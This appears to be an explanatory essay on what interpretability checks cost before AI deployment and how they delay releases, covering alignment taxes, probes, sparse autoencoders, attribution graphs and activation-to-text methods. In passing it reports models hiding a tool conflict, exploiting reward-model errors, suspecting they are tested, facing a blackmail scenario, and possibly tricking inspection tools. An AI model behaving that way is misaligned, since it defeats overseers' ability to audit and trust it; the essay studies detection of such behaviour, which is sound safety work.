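# The Cost of Interpretability Checks Before AI Deployment, and Whether Slowing Training Is a Fair Objection to Safety Techniques

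## What the objection says and which costs it counts

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. Researchers examine the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and its activations, the values it computes while turning an input into an output. Before deploying a model, a developer can use interpretability to check it for signs of hidden or unwanted behaviour. These checks take staff, computing power and time. A common objection to them, as to many other safety measures, is that they slow AI development too much.

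Suppose a company finishes training a model, and its interpretability team asks for two weeks to examine the model's internals. A manager objects that this would slow the company down. The manager may well be right, but the objection has at least three readings. Customers might get the model two weeks later, the company's own staff might start using it two weeks later, or training of the next model might begin two weeks later. These losses differ a good deal in size, and a check can cause one without the others.

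### The stages of a model's life

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Each step adjusts the model's weights a little. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so that they can go back if something breaks and colleagues can study the model before training ends. Post-training then turns the model into something people can use. Trainers give it examples of good answers to copy, then use reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, human raters or automatic checks score them, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores.

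The model is then deployed, often inside the company first. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, partly for research and programming for the next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, describes a review of internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they attributed much of the gain to help from AI itself.

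Public release usually comes last, but the order isn't strict, since a company can use a checkpoint before training is finished. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a mandatory wait before internal use and, for this sort of reason, applies it to checkpoints from every stage of training.

In most tests of a model, testers ask questions and grade only the answers. A model can pass all of them and still misbehave on an input that nobody tried. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the model computes to reach its answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in an essay on the field that for decades the conventional wisdom held that this was impossible and that the models were black boxes. He names Chris Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme of this research. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI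 safety* (2019), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes an exercise from Olah's former team at OpenAI that shows how this work differs from ordinary testing. One researcher tampers with an image classifier, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and the team judges its tools by how reliably they catch such changes. An output test finds the fault only if somebody happens to show the network a dog and a cat together.

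### Three alignment taxes

The manager is complaining about what is usually called the alignment tax, which is any extra cost of making a model safe or aligned (roughly, getting it to do what people intend). The idea goes back at least to Yudkowsky (2017). *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* argued that aligning an advanced AI takes longer because it needs extra code and testing, and because its builders cannot do everything the fastest way. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, discussed the tax in an April 2020 talk, cited in the wiki entry *alignment tax*. According to markovial and Dakara's entry on the term for the Alignment Forum, he distinguished two ways of dealing with it. Developers can become willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it until developers will accept it. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned model.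 At the other extreme, aligning a model would remove all of its performance, leaving nothing useful to deploy.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the end of 2022.

The performance tax is a loss of ability. On some task the unaligned model scores Z and the aligned one scores Z′, which is lower. Leike preferred to express the loss in computing power: if the aligned model needs T% more computation while it answers in order to climb back to Z, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one pays 100%. (For a model that writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks Leike gives 40%. By the reckoning of his first example it should be 30%, since the model would have written one of the four anyway.)

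This tax can also be negative. OpenAI made InstructGPT by post-training its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. The first version did somewhat worse than GPT-3 on question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the post-training. Yet on prompts from OpenAI's users, human raters on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion, because a model with only pretraining has not been trained to be helpful and is hard to steer.

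The development tax covers researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, though he called this estimate pretty rough. Most of that spending did not depend on the size of the model, so the same effort would have been a smaller share of a larger model's cost, though he expected developers of larger models to spend more on alignment. A high percentage tax can still add little to the total cost if it applies to a small part of it. In another of Leike's examples, AI systems do the alignment research for a new model, using computing power that costs 1% of the model's development cost. A 1,000% tax on that research would raise its cost to 11% of the model's development cost.

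The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between the pretrained model and a sufficiently aligned one. OpenAI's pipeline at the time had many steps, done in sequence: collecting prompts and demonstrations, fine-tuning the model on them, collecting comparisons between answers, training a reward model (a second network that predicts which answers people prefer), reinforcement learning, and human evaluation. Each step needed its own debugging. For GPT-3, the whole process took about nine months. By the time of the post, OpenAI could reuse much of the data and code and get a pretty good model within three months. These figures describe one company's models in the early 2020s and don't show how long the process takes a developer in 2026. Leike also warned against assuming that the time will keep falling, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques, which someone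 has to build first.

Two other sets of terms from 2020 make many of the same distinctions. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks whether each proposal has "training competitiveness", meaning that a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead completely. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, compares systems on performance, on the cost of building and running them, and on date, which is how soon someone can create them. The manager's complaint is mostly about the date, and how much a delay matters depends on what rivals are doing.

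In Leike's terms, the two-week check has no performance tax if the team finds nothing, because customers get exactly the weights that came out of training. The company still pays a development tax in salaries and computing power, and the check delays release by up to two weeks. Two weeks is about 5% of a nine-month pipeline and about 15% of a three-month one, so a check of fixed length takes up a larger share of the pipeline as the other steps get faster.

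### Delaying a release and slowing training

A check after training delays deployment but doesn't by itself slow training. If a model finishes training on Friday, the chips that trained it are free, and the company can start the next run on Monday while the interpretability team is still working. Training slows only if the next run waits for the check, which can happen in a few ways.

A company or regulator may choose to pause training while a checkpoint is tested. Under annawang's proposal, a waiting period can block public release, internal use, or the training of later checkpoints, and each is a separate setting. The version annawang favours lets training continue, and it does not count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as using that checkpoint. One reason is that developers would hand over fewer checkpoints for testing if each one stopped the run.

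The next round of training may also build on the model being examined. Hubinger discusses a scheme in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult an earlier version of the model, and the process then repeats with the improved version. An overseer inspects the model for signs of deception each time the version it imitates changes. Because this check happens between rounds of training, a slow check delays everything after it.

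The least visible way a check can delay later models is through internal deployment. If staff can't use the new model until the check is over, and it would have sped up their research, its successor arrives later even though no chips sat idle. The length of the delay depends on how much the new model improves on the one they already have. If it would make them a tenth faster, two weeks without it sets their research back by about a day and a half.

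The overhead of a technique that works inside training is much harder to avoid, and it recurs on every run. If a safety measure adds 10% to the computation of a run that would otherwise take 100 days, the run takes 110 days on the same chips. The developer can still finish in 100 days by using 10% more chips, which counts as a development tax, or by training the model about 9% less, which counts as a performance tax.

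Anthropic accepted several of these delays at once in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and set a 14-day waiting period before it would use a newly trained model for research on future ones. The episode shows one developer treating release, training and internal use as three separate things to delay. The company gave better security and better alignment as its reasons for the pretraining delay, so this is not a measurement of the cost of an interpretability check. Tech Trenches' commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date.

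### The objection at full strength

The objection to a check after training starts with the revenue a developer loses while a finished model goes unsold. Leike noted that each day of delay has a commercial opportunity cost if customers would pay for the model as it is, and for a large developer the sums are now big. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's close reading of the company's share prospectus, gives a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $183 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth (an assumption to show scale), a two-week wait forgoes about $256 million, not counting the interpretability team's salaries. Longer holds can also weaken a company's competitive position. Tech Trenches relates that Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably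 given up much of a lead of several months. Delay also postpones benefits to the public. Even Amodei (2026), who argues for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects enormous benefits from AI in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty.

No one knows in advance that the wait will be two weeks. Olah compared this kind of check to a "mulligan", a golfer's free second shot, because a team that finds something wrong can throw the model away and start over, though the developer then has to pay for another training run. Hubinger worries that if checks are done between rounds of training, the process may never produce a model transparent enough to pass. He also thinks a check after training is unlikely to catch a model that actively tries to trick the tools, so the company could wait the full two weeks and still release a deceptive model. He proposes building the checks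 into training so that the deception never develops, but this moves the cost into training, where it is hardest to avoid.

The objection to a safety technique used during training is that its cost grows with the size of the training run and recurs with each new one. Anthropic has agreed to pay one supplier about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At that price, a technique that needed a tenth more capacity would add about $310 million a month and might not make the model more capable. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

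Delays during training also accumulate over successive runs, while delays after training accumulate only if the next run has to wait. If ten 100-day runs happen one after another, a 10% overhead with no extra chips makes the tenth model 100 days late. A two-week check after each run makes the tenth model 14 days late, the same as the first, if the next run can start during the check, but 140 days late if it has to wait for the check to finish.

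## What interpretability methods cost to run

The interpretability team that asked for two weeks could spend them very differently depending on the method. Some methods take a few hours on a single chip, and others use a noticeable share of the computing power it took to train the model. Still others run quickly, but a researcher then spends hours working out what the result means.

It helps to separate what the team pays once for each model from what it pays for every question it asks. Call the set-up cost S. Each question then costs c in computing power and t hours of somebody's time. If an hour of that time costs w, a check with N questions costs

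S + N × (c + w × t)

Here, a question is one thing the team wants to know, such as what an internal feature responds to or why the model produced an odd output. A method with a large S can still be economical for a developer with thousands of questions. If a person needs three hours to read each answer, even a method with almost no set-up becomes very expensive.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token passes through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token's activations form a list of numbers, h. To test whether a model recognises dangerous requests, a team runs it on some dangerous requests and some harmless ones and records h at one layer. The team then fits the probe by finding a list of weights v and a number b that make v · h + b positive for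 the dangerous requests and negative for the harmless ones.

In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, h contains 4,096 numbers, so the simplest probe has 4,097 weights. Applying it takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token. The model itself needs roughly 16 billion, by the usual estimate of two operations per weight, so c is close to zero.

Most of the human work comes before the probe is first used, when somebody chooses the property to detect and labels example texts. Afterwards, somebody has to set the score that triggers an alarm and review the alarms. Activations are arranged differently in a new model, so the team must fit the probe again, but it can reuse the labelled texts.

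The drawback of a probe is that it detects only what somebody thought to look for. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a tool that describes activations in words. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which the model completes with "Athens" without mentioning Plato, and then looked for the missing name in the activations. Using one probe for each of the 32 layers, they found it in 85.6% of cases, against 91.0% with the other tool. The gap is small, but the probes were choosing from a fixed set of names, which a team wouldn't have if it didn't know what it was looking for.

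### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a way of looking inside a model without naming the target in advance. A single activation usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time doesn't get far. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from a handful of them. If x is the original list, the autoencoder computes

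f = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where f holds the strength of every feature, x̂ is the rebuilt list, and σ is a function that sets weak features to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty for using too many features at once. The hope is that each surviving feature stands for one concept, such as Spanish verbs or requests about explosives.

The largest public examples come from Google. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion weights. The autoencoders have from about 16,000 to about a million features, and training aims for 10 to 150 active features per token. The researchers note that a good set of autoencoders is still costly compared with probes.

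Google DeepMind (2024) put the computing power used for the first Gemma Scope at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion weights. Gemma 2 9B was trained by distillation, in which a model learns from another model's predictions, and the comparison leaves out the computing power used to produce those predictions. Including it would lower the share.

The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, or 22.5 million gigabytes. For example, recording activations at three points per layer in a 40-layer model, with 4,000 two-byte numbers at each point, produces just under a megabyte per token, so a billion tokens of text would fill about a petabyte. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 20 pebibytes would cost about $450,000 a month.

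The 15% covered a whole suite of networks, though, and a team with a suspicion about one layer could train just one. Google's researchers trained autoencoders at three points in each layer. In Gemma Scope 2, they trained them in two sizes and at two levels of sparsity at each point, which makes 12 per layer. They added eight transcoders per layer (related networks used for tracing answers) and made a second version of everything for the chat models. That comes to 40 networks per layer, before counting the extra ones at selected depths.

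Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 for outside researchers to use in debugging and auditing. Google paid the set-up cost once, and many teams can use the result. A developer that keeps its model private pays the full set-up cost itself.

A developer has to train new autoencoders for a newly pretrained model, but can mostly reuse them for a post-trained version of the same model. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model's autoencoders on conversations with the chat model, which made training converge faster. Pepper and colleagues used autoencoders from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B directly on its chat version, and they transferred well.

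### Naming the features

Training produces thousands of features identified only by number. To name one by hand, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common. If naming each feature took five minutes, a dictionary of 262,144 features would take about 22,000 hours, or eleven years for one person working full time.

Labeling features is the job that automation has changed most. In the standard method, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a one-line label. McDougall and colleagues also automated the grading. A model gets the label and a shuffled set of passages, and must pick out the ones that activate the feature. A good label makes this easy.

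One-line feature labels can be badly wrong. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a feature that was labeled as "knowledge and understanding" of technology and troubleshooting but actually responds to informal French. Their system, InterpAgent, treats a label as a hypothesis to test. A language model writes some texts that should activate the feature and some similar ones that shouldn't. The system runs the target model on these texts and records the activations, and the language model then revises the label based on the failures. The system repeats this four times. If two quite different labels do equally well, it reports both, since some features respond to more than one thing.

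Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the cost on 26 features, with OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini writing the labels:

| | One-line label | InterpAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per feature | 1 | 13 |
| Tokens per feature | 727 | 16,867 |
| Seconds per feature | 7.4 | 176.3 |
| Dollars per feature | 0.0002 | 0.0061 |

The reported overhead is 34 times in money, but the amounts are small. A thousand features cost about $6, and the dictionary of 262,144 features would cost about $1,600. Running the features one after another would take almost a year and a half, but running a thousand at a time would take about 13 hours.

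Better models cost more. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project about $124 per 1,000 features for gpt-5.4, the most expensive model they list. Their projection for gpt-4o-mini is $1.86, less than a third of the cost they measured for that model. If the gpt-5.4 projection is low by a similar factor, the true price may be closer to $400. At that price, the whole dictionary would cost around $100,000, a small expense for a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI.

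It is less clear how much the extra calls improve the labels. One of the revised labels beat the original for 79% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and for 83% when Claude 4 Sonnet did. But each feature had up to four revised labels and only one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. With gpt-4o-mini, revised labels won only 64% of the time, which is below that rate. The French feature and the warnings about features with two meanings are real improvements, but these win rates aren't good evidence that the typical label gets better.

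### Attribution graphs

The team can use named features to see which concepts are active at a layer, but not how the model got from the prompt to its answer. Each attribution graph is an attempt to trace that route for one answer.

To build one, researchers first train the transcoders mentioned above. Each layer of a model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which then processes each token on its own. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features. If researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and hold the attention pattern fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one becomes linear, so they can calculate it exactly. In the simplest case, a feature with strength a writes along a direction d, a later feature reads along a direction e, and the first contributes a × (d · e) to the second. Software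 computes these contributions for all the features active on the prompt and prunes the ones that hardly affect the answer, leaving a network of features connected by arrows.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, the model had to solve a simple arithmetic problem using a code tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the attribution graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output. The 91 feature came from an answer the model had already worked out while reading the question.

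Tracing a whole answer takes more set-up than using a few autoencoders, because it has to cover every layer. Cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can write to its own layer and all later ones, need even more. Their number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, so a model twice as deep needs about four times as many transcoder weights. McDougall and colleagues reduced the growth in computation to roughly linear by computing with only the few features active at once, and they started from single-layer networks they had already trained. They still had to store all the weights, which they split across many devices. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights.

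A researcher then has to read the graph by grouping related features, guessing at the mechanism and testing the guess, for example by switching a feature off. In its circuit-tracing work, published in March 2025, Anthropic estimated that this takes a few hours for a single short prompt. At three hours each, 50 strange answers would take one researcher 150 hours, or nearly four weeks, so t dominates the formula.

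There are signs that graphs have become easier to read since then. McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders need fewer features than single-layer ones to account for a given share of the answer, which leaves less to read. However, they illustrate this with a single prompt on a small model, and they didn't time anyone reading. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), written fourteen months after the circuit-tracing work, still says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". The number of graphs a team needs has probably fallen, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest finding an explanation with a quicker tool, then confirming it with methods that may need more resources, such as the graph for the 491 case.

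### Turning activations into text

The quicker tool describes activations in ordinary language. In the version that needs less compute, the model describes its own activations. Pepper and colleagues take the activations for one token and insert them in place of the word in a prompt about that word's meaning, which the model then completes. This is unreliable on its own because the model produces fluent nonsense if the inserted numbers are slightly too large or too small. Pepper and colleagues therefore train an adapter, which multiplies the activations by a learned number and adds a learned list of numbers before inserting them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter has 4,097 weights, the same number as the simplest probe, and the model itself stays unchanged.

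Training an adapter takes hours:

| Size of model (weights) | Hours | A100 chips | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–14 billion | 4–6 | 1 | 4–6 |
| 32 billion | 6–8 | 2 | 12–16 |
| 70–72 billion | 9–15 | 3 | 27–45 |

A GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, even the largest adapter costs less than $100. All the experiments together took 180–220 GPU-hours, mostly to evaluate the adapters rather than train them. Pepper and colleagues also mention about 10 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-weight model, which doesn't match their table.

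These numbers exclude the cost of the descriptions that an adapter needs for its training activations. One source of descriptions is a labelled sparse autoencoder, which costs much more to produce than the adapter. The other, cheaper source is an AI model. Pepper and colleagues asked models about some 50,000 Wikipedia topics, recorded the activations and paid about $300 for another AI model to describe the topics.

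Asking the questions also takes little computing power. For the Plato test, the researchers generated ten descriptions at each of 20 tokens and 32 layers, or 6,400 descriptions per prompt. Running all 500 prompts took about 12 GPU-hours, or less than a minute and a half of GPU time per prompt. But on the prompts where both the trained adapter and the untrained method succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions named the missing person or thing. The researchers could search for Plato because they knew the answer, but an auditor who didn't know it would have to notice about 270 mentions of the name among thousands of other guesses.

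Anthropic's natural language autoencoders take more compute to run and don't need labelled activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token and writes a description of them. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor do this accurately, while the reconstructor is trained by ordinary supervised learning. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the rebuilt one.

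This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some runs drifted into garbled text. The researchers now start by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and add a penalty that keeps the verbalizer from changing too much. After training on the summaries, the pair typically recovers 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%, but each doubling of the number of training steps adds only about the same improvement.

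The verbalizer is as large as the original model, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one it reads. For a layer two-thirds of the way up, the pair has about 1.7 times as many layers as the original model. Each pair is specific to one model and one layer, and the choice of layer can affect what it reveals. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit errors in its reward model. The output of autoencoders just below the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while the output of those two-thirds of the way up did not. A team that doesn't know the right layer may have to train several autoencoders.

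Each question also costs much more than it would with a probe. A description of the activations at a single token can run to nearly 500 tokens. To test whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, which requires up to 25,000 tokens of description per transcript. Describing every token of a 3,000-token answer would take up to 1.5 million. Sampling saves money but can miss evidence. In a test where the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer, the sampled descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's visible text did, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to catch the relevant passage.

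The descriptions are easy to read but often wrong in their details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the writing in the descriptions got worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read for broad themes, give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and check anything important by other means.

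An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before the message gave any good reason to. The team suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and then found such examples in the data. The descriptions provided a lead, but people had to work out what it implied and search the data.

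The activation oracle, a model fine-tuned to answer specific questions about activations, is a related method that takes less computing power to train. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that oracles with simpler preparatory training often did about as well as those built from their autoencoders. However, rewording a question could change the scores by 10%, and the oracles confidently made things up. The researchers found these inventions harder to spot because the oracle can build a story around the question. Extra work for the reader may therefore offset some of the computing power saved in training.

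### Where the human work has gone

Automation has clearly cut the work of describing features. A model can label a feature for a fraction of a cent and can also search for features worth labelling. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested an automated search, InterpAgent, on a small model of Python code. Other researchers had taken about a day to find four important neurons in that model by hand, and InterpAgent found two of them in under two minutes. This comparison slightly overstates InterpAgent's advantage, because somebody had already chosen the categories of code to compare. These included strings in single quotes and strings in double quotes. One of the neurons it missed responds to both, so comparing those categories couldn't reveal it.

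Automation also lets people make some judgements during set-up rather than for every question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote instructions for an AI grader to decide whether each description implied that the model suspected it was being tested. They graded 186 descriptions by hand and found that the grader agreed with them 97% of the time. The grader could then handle any number of transcripts. They did much the same for whole audits, in which an AI agent questions a suspect model, reads its activations and writes a report. The researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the AI grader until its grades matched theirs, and let it grade the rest.

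In the formula, this adds some hours to S and brings t close to zero for most transcripts, but not for those the grader flags. The grader flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions by Anthropic staff, and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests. At that rate, 10,000 sessions would produce 400 false alarms, which would take about 67 hours to read at ten minutes each.

A harder problem is checking whether a description is true of the model, because the 97% measures only agreement about what the description means. A machine can check the truth of some claims. If a feature is labeled as responding to event handlers in code, a model can write such code and test whether the feature becomes active. Pepper and colleagues used this test on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Labels from their best adapter passed about 70% of the time, against 50% for the labels it had learned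 from. But no such test exists for a claim that the model believed it was being watched, because nobody can observe the belief directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to test this kind of claim indirectly. For example, they made test prompts more realistic and confirmed that the signs of suspicion tended to become rarer. Researchers still have to design these experiments, and cheaper computing reduces that part of t the least.

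| Method | Set-up for each model | Computing per question | Human judgement per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | One small classifier per property; labelled texts can be reused | Close to zero | Reviewing alarms |
| Sparse autoencoders | About 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training computation and 20 pebibytes of storage for a full suite; fine-tuning for a post-trained version | One small extra network per layer examined | Deciding which features matter |
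| Automated feature labels | A trained sparse autoencoder | $0.0002 for a one-line label, $0.006 with InterpAgent | |
| Attribution graph | Transcoders for every layer | | A few hours per short prompt in March 2025 |
| Self-interpretation adapter | 4–6 GPU-hours at 7–14 billion weights, 27–45 at 70–72 billion, plus described activations | Under 1.5 GPU-minutes for 6,400 descriptions at 8 billion weights | Picking out the true descriptions |
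| Natural language autoencoder | Reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, for one layer | Up to 500 tokens per activation, or 25,000 for a 50-token sample | Confirming important claims by other methods |

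## How the cost of a method becomes days of delay

The manager who objected to the two-week check cares more about the release date than about GPU-hours or salaries. How much an investigation delays the release depends on how long it takes from start to finish and what else the company is waiting for, so a cheap investigation can add a week and an expensive one may add no delay.

### A formula for the delay

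Suppose the interpretability team needs S days to set up its tools. The tools then turn up N leads that somebody has to look into, such as a feature that becomes active at odd moments or a description of the activations that mentions deceiving the user. Each lead takes h hours, and the team has k investigators who work eight-hour days. Other teams are testing the same model for other reasons, so the company won't release it for W days in any case. The check then delays the release by

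delay = max(0, S + N × h / (8 × k) − W)

S is a number of days here, whereas it was a sum of money in the formula for running costs. The delay can't fall below zero, because finishing the check early doesn't make the other tests finish sooner.

Suppose a check takes 5 working days to set up and has 200 leads, each of which takes 4 hours to investigate. That is 800 hours of work. A team of 10 investigators gets through 80 hours a day, so the leads take 10 days and the whole check takes 15. If the other tests run at the same time and take 10 days, the check delays the release by 5 working days, or one calendar week.

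Project planners call the chain of steps that sets the finishing date the critical path. In this example the check is on it and the other tests aren't. Small changes can reverse that:

| Change to the example | Length of check (days) | Delay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 |
| Each lead takes 2 hours | 10 | 0 |
| Each lead takes 1 hour | 7.5 | 0 |
| Team finishes set-up on an earlier checkpoint | 10 | 0 |
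| 20 investigators | 10 | 0 |
| Other tests take 4 days | 15 | 11 |
| Other tests take 4 days and each lead takes 1 hour | 7.5 | 3.5 |

Cutting the time per lead from four hours to two removes the delay. Cutting it again to one hour saves another 200 hours of paid work but doesn't bring the release forward. Doubling the staff also removes the delay, although the company still pays for 800 hours of work.

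The last two rows are less favorable to these checks. If the other teams automate their tests, W shrinks, and a check that used to finish while those tests ran starts to delay the release, even though it is no slower than before.

W also differs between uses of the model. Anthropic waits 14 days, ten of them working days, before it uses a new model for research. An interpretability check that fits into those ten days wouldn't delay that research further, even if it delayed something else.

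All this assumes the teams can work at the same time. They can't if they need the same people, or if the interpretability team is waiting for chips. S depends heavily on access to chips. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that safety work got about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. A larger share for one week might shorten set-up a good deal, but would leave less computing power for other people's experiments.

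The team doesn't know N, the number of leads, in advance either, and extra leads can add more delay than fewer leads remove. Suppose each lead takes two hours, so that 200 leads would fit exactly. If the tools are equally likely to produce 100 leads or 300, the check takes either 7.5 days or 12.5. The delay is then either zero or 2.5 days, which averages 1.25 days, even though the average of 200 leads would cause no delay.

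### Starting on an earlier checkpoint

Doing the set-up early seems to be the easiest way to reduce delay. The post-training pipeline in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* took at least three months, which is plenty of time to train autoencoders on the pretrained model. Such autoencoders often work on the post-trained model with little or no adjustment.

What the team finds in an earlier checkpoint may not apply to the final model. A feature that looked suspicious may have a different role by the end of training, in which case the hours spent studying it are wasted. Worse, later training can introduce new faults. If reinforcement learning in the final weeks teaches the model to exploit errors in its scoring, studying the earlier checkpoint won't reveal that behavior.

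Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how much a little extra training can change a model. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, for three short rounds on its own answers to maths problems. Then they counted the problems it had lost, meaning those it solved on at least half of 128 attempts before the training and on fewer than about 41% afterwards. Out of 1,163 problems, the trained model lost between 88 and 106. An untrained copy tested the same way lost about 8 by chance.

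The researchers picked problems near the limit of the model's ability, so 8–9% isn't a typical rate of forgetting. They also measured only the model's answers, not its internals. Activations can change while the answers stay the same, so comparing answers can't establish that the findings from a checkpoint still hold.

It can also raise false alarms. When Xu and colleagues tested an unchanged model twice on 200 problems, taking one answer to each, 15 of the verdicts changed, mainly because the server was handling many requests at once, which slightly affects the output. Their study also included a safety test that was too small and falsely showed a 10-point fall in the model's refusals. A large enough test cost about $2.

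Suppose a team compares the final model with the checkpoint on 1,000 questions, one answer each. At the 7.5% rate, it would see about 75 differences even if nothing had changed, and ten investigators spending four hours on each difference would need almost four days. With 128 answers per problem, only one of the 200 verdicts changed. At that rate, which is rough because it rests on one changed verdict, the team would have five false leads and need a quarter of a day. The extra computation costs far less than the human work it replaces.

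A sensible plan is therefore to build the tools on the checkpoint and follow the leads on the final model. If adjusting the tools takes one day, the check in the example takes 11 days and the delay is one day. The team could also follow all 200 leads early and repeat only those that seem to have changed. Repeating 60 would take three days after training ends, well within the time the other tests take. But this raises the total work from 800 hours to 1,040, and the team still needs a way to look for faults that weren't in the checkpoint.

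### Why human review sets a floor

Faster chips and better software shrink S and the machine's part of h, but barely reduce the human part. If one of the four hours is human judgement, ten investigators need at least 2.5 days for 200 leads, however fast computation becomes.

More investigators lower this floor only up to a point, because some questions need a series of experiments where each result determines what to try next. If one serious lead takes three such experiments and each needs a day, that lead takes three days whether there are ten investigators or a hundred.

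AI systems can also sort the leads so that people review fewer of them. If a model passes on only 20 of the 200, reviewing them at an hour each takes people a quarter of a day. But the model may discard the one lead that mattered, and the delay formula doesn't account for this lower chance of catching the fault.

### Looking and fixing

The 5-day delay in the example covers only the search. If there is a 20% chance that the team finds something serious, and repairing it takes 20 days, the expected delay rises by 4 days to 9.

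The four-day delay is an average. Four out of five releases will need no repair, and the fifth will be 20 days late. The company may also have to check the repaired model again. If each repaired model has the same 20% chance of failing, the expected repair time rises from 4 days to 5, not counting the repeated checks. A repair could also take longer than 20 days. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports, citing the company's share prospectus, that a training run may take weeks or months and may not succeed, so a fault that forces the developer to repeat a run could delay the release far longer than any search.

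Those 4 days should not count as delay caused by the check. Suppose the company learned about the fault without running the check. If it would then choose to repair the fault, it prefers a late release to a faulty one, and the fault causes the 20-day delay. If it would release the model anyway, there is no repair and no repair delay. Either way, the check itself adds only the time it takes to run. The manager still needs to plan for 9 days, but someone deciding whether the check is worth doing should count only 5.

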